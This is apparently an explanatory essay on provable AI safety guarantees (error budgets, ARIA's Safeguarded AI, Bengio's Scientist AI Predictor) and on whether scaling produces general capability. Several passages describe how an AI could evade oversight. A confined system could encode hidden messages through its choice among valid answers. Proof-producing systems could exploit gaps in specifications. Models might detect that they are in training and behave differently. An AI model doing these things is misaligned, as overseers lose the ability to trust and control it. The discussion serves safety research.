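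Specifications also get harder to write as a system's job becomes more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on obscure facts about their life, and a rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but a rule that a self-driving car must not hit one is much easier to state.

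### The error budget

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of disaster is at most one in a million according to the world model, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits the relevant danger. Then

probability of disaster ≤ 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001

Making the proof a thousand times stronger would lower this total by less than 0.01%, while halving the chance of an omission would cut the total nearly in half. The 1% is a worst case, because an omitted danger may never occur. But even if it occurred in only one use in a hundred, it would add one in 10,000 to the total, a hundred times as much as the proof allows.

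In the tank example, the omitted danger might be a burst pipe upstream that raises the level by 10 centimetres a minute. Over the certified three minutes, the level would then rise from 90 to 120 centimetres. The proof would contain no error, and further proving would not reveal the pipe.

The budget also shrinks over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe within the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

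(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this is about 92% for a day and 55% for a week. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion.

One remedy is to certify the system for a short period and then certify it again. Each certificate covers less risk, but 365 one-day certificates cover the same year, so the total risk falls only if people correct the model in between. A runtime monitor can help by comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions and handing control to a simple backup if they disagree. In the tank, a reading every ten seconds would show the level rising by 1.7 centimetres when the model allows at most 0.5, and the backup could open the valve. A reading once a minute would come too late, because the level would already be at 100.

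The proof can't supply the 1%, so engineers have to estimate it from experience with the model, as they would any other failure rate. A guarantee of this kind therefore still depends on statistics and judgement, but outsiders can examine the question because the model's assumptions are explicit.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that nobody can build adequate models of the threats that matter most. He thinks researchers would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict what a new virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data they would need to start such a simulation. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

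Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a safety proof needs limits that hold, not exact predictions. The proof for the tank works even though the tank's model doesn't predict the rain. For a virus, she proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

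Ammann is right that a limit requires less knowledge than a prediction, but her example also leaves room for error. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, which a model that covers only natural entry would omit. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would avoid the biology by having a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and requiring proof that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. Engineers can state that property exactly, but the board must make the difficult judgement about which sequences to approve.

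The two sides partly agree about how well the method can deal with people. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a chatbot's answer won't misinform, because the developer can't know who will read it or where they will repost it. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open a domain, and that the method suits few problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

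This concession supports a complaint from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the proposal. He objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage, and that people could confine a dangerous general system and use only its verified outputs. That would let people use some of the system's abilities safely, but it wouldn't provide a guarantee for the conversational systems that more than a billion people use.

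Even a verified answer could carry a hidden message out of confinement. If a million designs all meet the specification, the system's choice among them can convey about 20 bits. Ammann would therefore ask for a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few engineering problems have a single correct answer, so she would also accept a limit on the system's freedom to choose.

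Dickson claims that no engineered system has ever come with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Engineers verified the software of NASA's Perseverance lander before it reached Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

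Ammann cites aviation and railways, where engineers already rely on formally verified properties. Both sides accept that such proofs hold only relative to a model, and their remaining disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". A proof combined with an honest estimate of the model's error counts as a guarantee in the five-part sense, with a permitted failure rate well above zero, but it does not justify the certainty that "guaranteed safe" suggests to most readers.

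Hatfield-Dodds also finds it odd to plan for runtime monitoring if one believes in the guarantee. Monitoring still has a place in the error budget because it reduces the part of the risk that the proof cannot reduce. His demand for a working demonstration is harder to answer. He doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative enough to prove anything important about a complicated system, and papers alone are unlikely to resolve that doubt.

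### Working examples and the UK's programme

The best working examples come from software. Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, correctly implements its specification. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later used seL4 in a programme called HACMS. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that verified components withstood sustained attack by hired hackers, including on a helicopter that carries people. But attackers have broken some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not model.

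The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, proving a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

Engineers also have proofs for some controllers in aircraft, cars and robots, based on hand-built models. Dalrymple and colleagues describe more ambitious uses, such as household robots, medical diagnosis and an AI that stabilises the climate. They name the parts a guarantee would need for these uses but don't supply a world model or a proof. The climate goal, "Ensure the stability of the climate system", also still needs a specification.

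Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest test of the idea described here, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed first and Ammann directs now. The original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a verified gate. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would develop methods for such quantitative guarantees.

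The programme then changed course twice. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the task because he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, although existing projects continue to their scheduled end.

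Ammann also gives a political reason, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such gates had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. A further call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Each team must state its assumptions and threat model, and ARIA has a separate team attack the results.

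This is a sensible place to look for early successes, because software has exact rules and attackers reveal mistakes quickly. For the same reasons, the programme will provide less evidence about Dickson's main objection. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that anyone can model a power grid and its operators well enough to let an untrusted AI run it.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

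Supporters expect this kind of guarantee to improve as AI becomes more capable. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. A stronger AI could find proofs that previously took too much effort, while people went on trusting the same small program. If this works, it avoids the large amount of testing needed to show ever lower failure rates, because a proof that rules out failure within the model meets any limit set on the failure rate.

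Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that major help with the whole method would come only with superintelligence, too late to be useful. There is now very strong evidence that AI can help with proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Dozens of people compiled it, and volunteer mathematicians certified it within a day.

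Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof. It is therefore at level 9 in the table, not level 10. Nobody has to trust Claude or understand every step, but people do have to confirm that the theorem's statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. That is a far shorter job, because mathematicians already agree on what the hypothesis means.

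Most software has no such agreed statement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. Requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input rules out that program, but still permits one that takes a year to run or sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

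In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argued that proofs are much harder for an AI system to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds for proving that a program meets its specification, but a system under pressure to produce proofs may exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Ammann therefore expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as proving becomes easier.

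Greater capability could make those gaps more dangerous. Suppose that, of the plans that meet a specification, one in a million would cause a disaster that the specification's author forgot to forbid. A system that picks one of these plans at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the disastrous one. A system that compares a million of them at random has about a 63% chance of finding it, and will choose it if it scores best. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI could also help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree, though people would still have to decide which version they meant.

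AI-verified software has not yet had a test as convincing as the Riemann proof. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. This shows how fast AI can write code, which is why people want automatic proofs, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. ARIA's eight projects should show how much AI can reduce the effort that went into seL4, and whether the specifications hold up against attackers.

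### A predictor with no aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and another of Dalrymple's co-authors, is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. In this design, the safeguard itself is a neural network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true but doesn't try to bring anything about. In a larger system, it could forecast the harm that another AI's proposed action would cause, and ordinary code could then block the action.

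The network is trained to estimate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by giving each possible explanation of the world a prior weight and then adjusting the weights according to how well each explains the data. Calculating the posterior exactly is usually impossible, so the network learns an approximation. Two features of the training are meant to keep the approximation accurate.

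The first is how the data are labelled. Most text is labelled as a claim somebody made, and only measurements, proofs and similar evidence are labelled as facts. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is harmless, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote that, and whether the drug is harmless is a separate question. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue the text as its author might.

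The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A Predictor could cause a bank run by publishing a forecast of one. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, they would teach it to cause bank runs. Bengio's team would instead train it on a fixed data set. Later events may enter the data set for a later training run, but nobody selects the current Predictor for having caused them.

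A guardrail then compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the chance of a harm could rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000 without the Predictor counting as dangerous.

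Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of randomly initialised Predictors that are dangerous in any band before training. C is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous share in any band. After training, the dangerous share is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so at most C × R overall. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

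Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 crucial messages each, and a Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They argue that C stays small because training provides no signal about which Predictors are dangerous.

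The figure of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and it assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not. The argument is weakest when errors share a cause, as they often do in neural networks. If a single misunderstanding, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors shared it, then 1% would be dangerous. The team accepts that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

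The guardrail must also account for harms that build up over many answers. If it allows each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01 and the increases add up, 1,000 answers could raise a one-in-a-million risk to about one in 46. A real system would need a limit on the total increase, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that limit to future work.

Scientist AI is often presented as a design that becomes safer with more computation. A result simpler than the paper's main theorem supports this by showing that the Predictor's risk approaches that of the ideal posterior as computation grows. It assumes that training converges to the posterior on the questions the system will meet, and that the posterior itself is safe enough behind the guardrail. The main theorem doesn't show that more computation makes the system safer, since its bound is the same at every step of training.

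More computation therefore reduces approximation errors but not ignorance. If the data contain no hint of a danger, even the ideal posterior may miss it. The theorem defines "dangerous" using that same posterior, so a missed danger doesn't count against the Predictor. This is the same problem as the omitted burst pipe, but in a world model that a network has learned. The argument also leaves out misuse, hostile questions and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

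*AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the two designs, using Scientist AI to anticipate risks and independent verification to control what the whole system does. The combination would help most where the two make different mistakes, for instance if the Predictor flagged a danger that the engineers had left out of a hand-built model.

So far the evidence for Scientist AI is theoretical. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test Scientist AI's core components at scale. By late November, LawZero had listed no results from a trained Predictor among its research. Its recent experimental paper studied existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights and found that they could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it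 is in training. This is another reason to want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour under observation.

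## Whether scaling alone produces general capability

The need for a safeguard that doesn't rely on a model's good behaviour depends on how capable models become. Developers have raised capability largely by scaling, and some expect further scaling to produce general capability, meaning competence across most of the cognitive tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones. Others think this will take a new kind of architecture or learning method. The case for scaling began with an unusually regular relationship between a language model's size, the amount of text it learns from and its loss.

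### The 2022 scaling law

OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its weights, data and computation grow. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the results with the formula

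L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

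1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the weights and ten times the data, the second term shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the third by 1.9:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement requires 100 times as much computation. The geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct token rises only from 14.4% to 16.3%, but the loss also falls half of the remaining distance to its floor of 1.69. We can't tell from the formula alone which of these descriptions matters more.

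More weights without more data would not have been enough. By the same formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would only get its loss down to 1.85.

Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected these constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they reconstructed the data and found that the published formula fit it poorly. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, a reduction almost a third smaller than under the original formula. For a budget like Chinchilla's, the corrected formula recommends a model with about 72 billion weights, close to the 70 billion the team used, whereas the original recommended 40 billion.

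The practical advice, to increase weights and data in equal proportion, survived the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per weight changes with the computing budget C in proportion to

C^((a − b)/(a + b))

When the budget grows a hundredfold, this ratio rises by 56% with the original exponents but falls by 11% with the corrected ones, so the corrected ratio stays fairly close to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked the correction against the original paper's figure. It confirmed the advice, but found that the uncertainty about how fast model size should grow was more than forty times what Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

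The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion weights, so the example with 700 billion extrapolates by a factor of more than 40. Smooth curves have often, but not always, remained accurate over extrapolations that large.

### What a lower loss does not predict

A new skill, like a rare disaster, may barely change a model's average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires multi-step arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.0005. A slight improvement in guessing common words could lower the average by the same amount. A scaling law that predicts average loss therefore doesn't predict which abilities the model will have.

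Scoring can also make smooth progress look sudden. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that recent analyses explain at least some apparent jumps in ability this way. This explanation doesn't make the jumps easier to foresee, because a forecaster would need to know how many steps a task takes and how reliably the model will perform each one.

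Scale may also change how a model learns. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tested models on "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language. Small models predicted much worse when the grammar was disrupted, while models with billions of weights predicted about equally well across the languages. The researchers conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on syntax. If so, a small model's weaknesses don't reliably predict a large one's.

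### Three readings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling is enough often mean different things by it.

| Reading | What developers increase | What they don't add |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining only | Weights, text and the computation for learning to predict it | Reinforcement learning, thinking time, tools |
| More computation of every kind | Also reinforcement learning and thinking time | New tools and better methods |
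| The whole current approach | Also tools, memory and steady refinements of method | A new kind of architecture or learning method |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and thinking time is the computation it uses on each answer.

The usual meaning of "scaling" has changed as training practice has changed. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) attributes progress from 2012 to 2020 mainly to larger models, and progress from 2020 to 2025 mainly to more data and computation. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Someone who said in 2020 that scaling would not be enough was therefore rejecting a much narrower claim than someone who says so now.

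The narrowest reading is the easiest to test, and few people now defend it. The broadest is hard to refute because its supporters can describe almost any success as a refinement. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, illustrates the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues call it an evolution of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. A critic could instead call it the missing ingredient. If continual learning proved both necessary and achievable, both sides could claim to have been right.

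### Where recent progress came from

Genewein and colleagues break the growth in "effective compute" into three yearly factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributes 17% of the growth, spending 38% and algorithms 45%. Some newer estimates put the algorithmic gain at six times a year, which would raise its share to 58%.

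Physical computation accounts for roughly half of recent growth. A definition of "scaling alone" that excluded all algorithmic improvement would leave out the other half. But most of that half comes from many small changes rather than a few inventions like the transformer. This best fits the broadest reading of "scaling alone".

The percentages don't cleanly separate the factors, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures only how much less computation a new method needs to match an older one, so it leaves out abilities that the older method could not have reached with any amount of computation. The figures also don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning or thinking time, so they can't show how much each contributed.

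Data may limit pretraining before money does. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but training current systems on it risks making them worse. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because a model produces new data by attempting tasks in a simulation. That helps with the two broader readings but not with pretraining on text.

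Another way to use more computation is to run many copies of a model at once. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that this mainly adds speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If each attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, then by the rule of three, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of solving it at least once. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Even when an attempt succeeds, somebody or something has to recognise the correct answer among the 300.

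### The record to late 2026

Capability has risen quickly on nearly every general measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched that score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

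METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model completes it only half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, so a long horizon does not show that a model is reliable.

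The programmer François Chollet started the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. Humans could solve all of them.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
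| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 174 (Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra about equal) |
| METR time horizon | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 79% (Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

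The ARC Prize organisation, which runs these tests, verified GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The other November ARC scores come from that post and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The same model gained almost 30 percentage points from a different setup. A benchmark score therefore measures the model together with the software around it, and the standard score understated what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with suitable support. How much credit the model deserves for the gain depends on what the software supplied. Letting a model keep its own notes between moves only removes an obstacle that human players never face, but software that reflects its designers' knowledge of the games would supply part of the solution. In either case, engineers improved the score without retraining the model,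 so the result supports the broadest reading of scaling more than the others.

The setup also affects comparisons between models. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points, but GPT-6.2 Astra would rank first in a table of best scores.

High scores can mislead in other ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into training data. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to nearly full marks in about 18 months. A saturated test can't show further progress, and models whose developers have spent a year trying to beat a particular test may have improved at little else.

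New mathematics is harder to dismiss. The Riemann hypothesis had no published proof for a model to memorise, and a computer checked the proof that Alpöge found with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that this proof, two nearly simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, and solutions to a series of combinatorial problems all appeared during ten days in November. Some of the combinatorial solutions came from a 16-year-old running AI software on her laptop. The article adds that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. These proofs show that current methods can produce original work of the highest difficulty, but not that they do so across most kinds of cognitive work.

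### Tasks that are easy to check

A computer can often check the result of work in mathematics and programming, unlike in many other jobs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

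Current scaling methods give a reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning needs rewards, and a proof checker or a set of program tests supplies millions of accurate ones with little effort. Running 300 attempts in parallel also works best if a program can pick out the one that succeeded. A human or a model has to judge a research paper or a business strategy, so developers face the problem of scalable oversight on those tasks.

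The gap may not last, because METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Narayanan has since written that agents' limitations in open-ended research, such as weak creativity and judgement, could soon disappear, but expects humans to be a bottleneck even then. On this view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. Narayanan cites software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

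That prediction is about how fast AI changes an industry, whereas general capability is about what a system can do. A system could be competent at most cognitive tasks for years before organisations rearranged themselves to use it. But if people remain a bottleneck because they do cognitive work that models can't, that is also evidence that models lack general capability. Narayanan's example doesn't show whether companies keep engineers because models can't do their remaining work or because nobody has yet tried using models for it.

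### Arguments that something is missing

Several critics think current systems learn in the wrong way. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system that needs enormous practice for each skill isn't very intelligent, however many skills it has. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* illustrates this with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II. It learned over 2,500 times more slowly than a person. The post argues that a five-game match favours the AI, but that a human would study its habits and overtake it over 100 games in a month.

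This described AlphaStar well, since its weights stayed fixed while its opponents learned. Language models can partly make up for fixed weights by adapting to the text they are working on. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of quick learning in unfamiliar games, and models' scores rose from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months. But what a model learns this way still normally lasts only as long as its working text, unless the system saves notes or developers retrain it. Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning among the clear weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning.

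In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models depend on human knowledge, because they imitate what people wrote and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He thinks general intelligence needs systems with goals that learn continually from experience. Training language models with reinforcement learning on tasks partly meets these requirements, but that training usually stops before people begin using the model.

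Yann LeCun objects that predicting text teaches a system too little about the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company whose networks learn a world model. His argument is strongest for robots and weaker for the cognitive tasks in this definition of general capability, many of which people do at a computer.

People who know that "dax" means jump can understand "dax twice" without an example. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested whether small networks trained on many invented languages had learned to apply rules this generally. In each test, the network received 14 examples from a new language and had to interpret other expressions.

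Their transformer answered 95.2% of new questions correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on form:

- It fell from 98.4% on inputs of two symbols to 64.5% on inputs of eight, the longest in training.
- It fell to 16.3% with nine symbols, even when the correct answer was no longer than those it had practised.
- It was 0% for a very simple kind of rule that was absent from training, one whose output is just one of its arguments.
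- The network could answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail to combine them.

Making the network larger didn't solve the problem. Widening it from 32 to 128 units raised its accuracy on the ordinary benchmark from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width to 256 added only 2.1 points. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures without learning the rules themselves.

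The study shows convincingly that a model can score high on a benchmark with only a narrow ability. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and train on far more varied data. Training on answers of at most eight symbols does little to teach a network that longer answers exist. The experiment on impossible languages is another reason for caution about extrapolating from small models, since large models coped with changes that small ones could not.

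Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that scale lets models cover a wide range of tasks, but argues that it doesn't let them restructure themselves. A transformer remains a transformer even when the problem suits a decision tree, which is a simple chain of yes-or-no tests. That is true of the network itself, but a system that gives a language model a programming tool can write a decision tree, run it and use the answer. The objection therefore applies much more to pretraining alone than to the current approach as a whole.

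*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with general capability, is impossible and not merely distant. It disputes two arguments to the contrary. The first is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. The second is that rising benchmark scores are evidence of growing general ability. Even if both arguments fail, AGI could still be possible. Doubts about benchmarks are also a weaker objection to machine-checked proofs that settle problems mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

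### Whether anyone needs a roadmap

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (November 2026) make a different argument in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They say the expectation of imminent AGI is baseless because nobody can give a precise roadmap to it, and anyone who knew how to build it would already have done so. In their view, companies are therefore counting on AI systems to find the way themselves, and they ask why machines should manage this when their makers can't. They also list possible bottlenecks in architecture, hardware, data and training environments, and in concepts that cognitive science has yet to discover.

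Days later, Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answered a video in which Hattiangadi makes the same argument. He objects that the argument would apply equally to every technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody had built an atomic bomb by 1939, but Szilard and Einstein had good reason to warn President Roosevelt about one.

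Häggström's reply shows that there may be reason to worry about AGI even if nobody knows how to build it. It doesn't show that AGI is near, and most technologies that people once imagined did not arrive within a few years. Deep learning also raises a problem for Hattiangadi and colleagues that nuclear physics doesn't, because developers routinely build systems that do things the developers couldn't do or explain. Training finds the solution. For example, programmers who would lose to any Go champion built programs that beat the champions. This lack of understanding is a serious problem for guarantees of control, but it has done little to hold back capability.

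The list of bottlenecks is the stronger part of the article. Any of them could slow progress, and a forecast that ignores them deserves little confidence. But they only make the outcome uncertain, which doesn't justify the article's conclusion that the probability of catastrophe must be minuscule.

### The case that the current approach could be enough

Genewein and colleagues make the most careful recent case that current methods could go very far, but they stop short of endorsing the idea. They report "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning, thinking time and tools as they now exist are insufficient for human-level AGI. They expect that some further developments will be needed, including much longer working memory, continual learning and better training for decisions in changing environments. Large communities of researchers already work on all of these. Genewein and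 colleagues therefore answer no on the two narrower readings of the question and leave the broadest one open.

The theoretical argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor. It gives every explanation of the data that a computer program could express an initial weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. It then discards the programs that the data contradict. No other predictor makes smaller errors on average across all computable worlds, weighted in the same way. Adding ideal planning gives AIXI, a theoretical agent that no other agent outperforms on the same average.

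No computer can run AIXI, but a large network trained to minimise its loss on very diverse data can, in principle, approximate its ideal predictor. The approximation improves with scale. Reinforcement learning and thinking time could then supply some of the planning. If that is right, the theory implies no limit below human ability for the current approach.

Theoretical results of this kind apply in the limit, which may take more computation to approach than is available. Known brute-force methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess, where progress came from searching more cleverly. They describe the theoretical arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. The main question is how much ability each additional unit of computation adds, and only experience can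 answer it.

Experience so far is encouraging for supporters of scaling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will be a thousand times larger in three years, and developers have reason to expect some of the missing parts to appear in that time. According to the same report, it is equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from 19 November, lists scaling as only one of four routes beyond AGI, alongside new paradigms, groups of cooperating agents and AI that improves itself.

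### How predicted limits have fared

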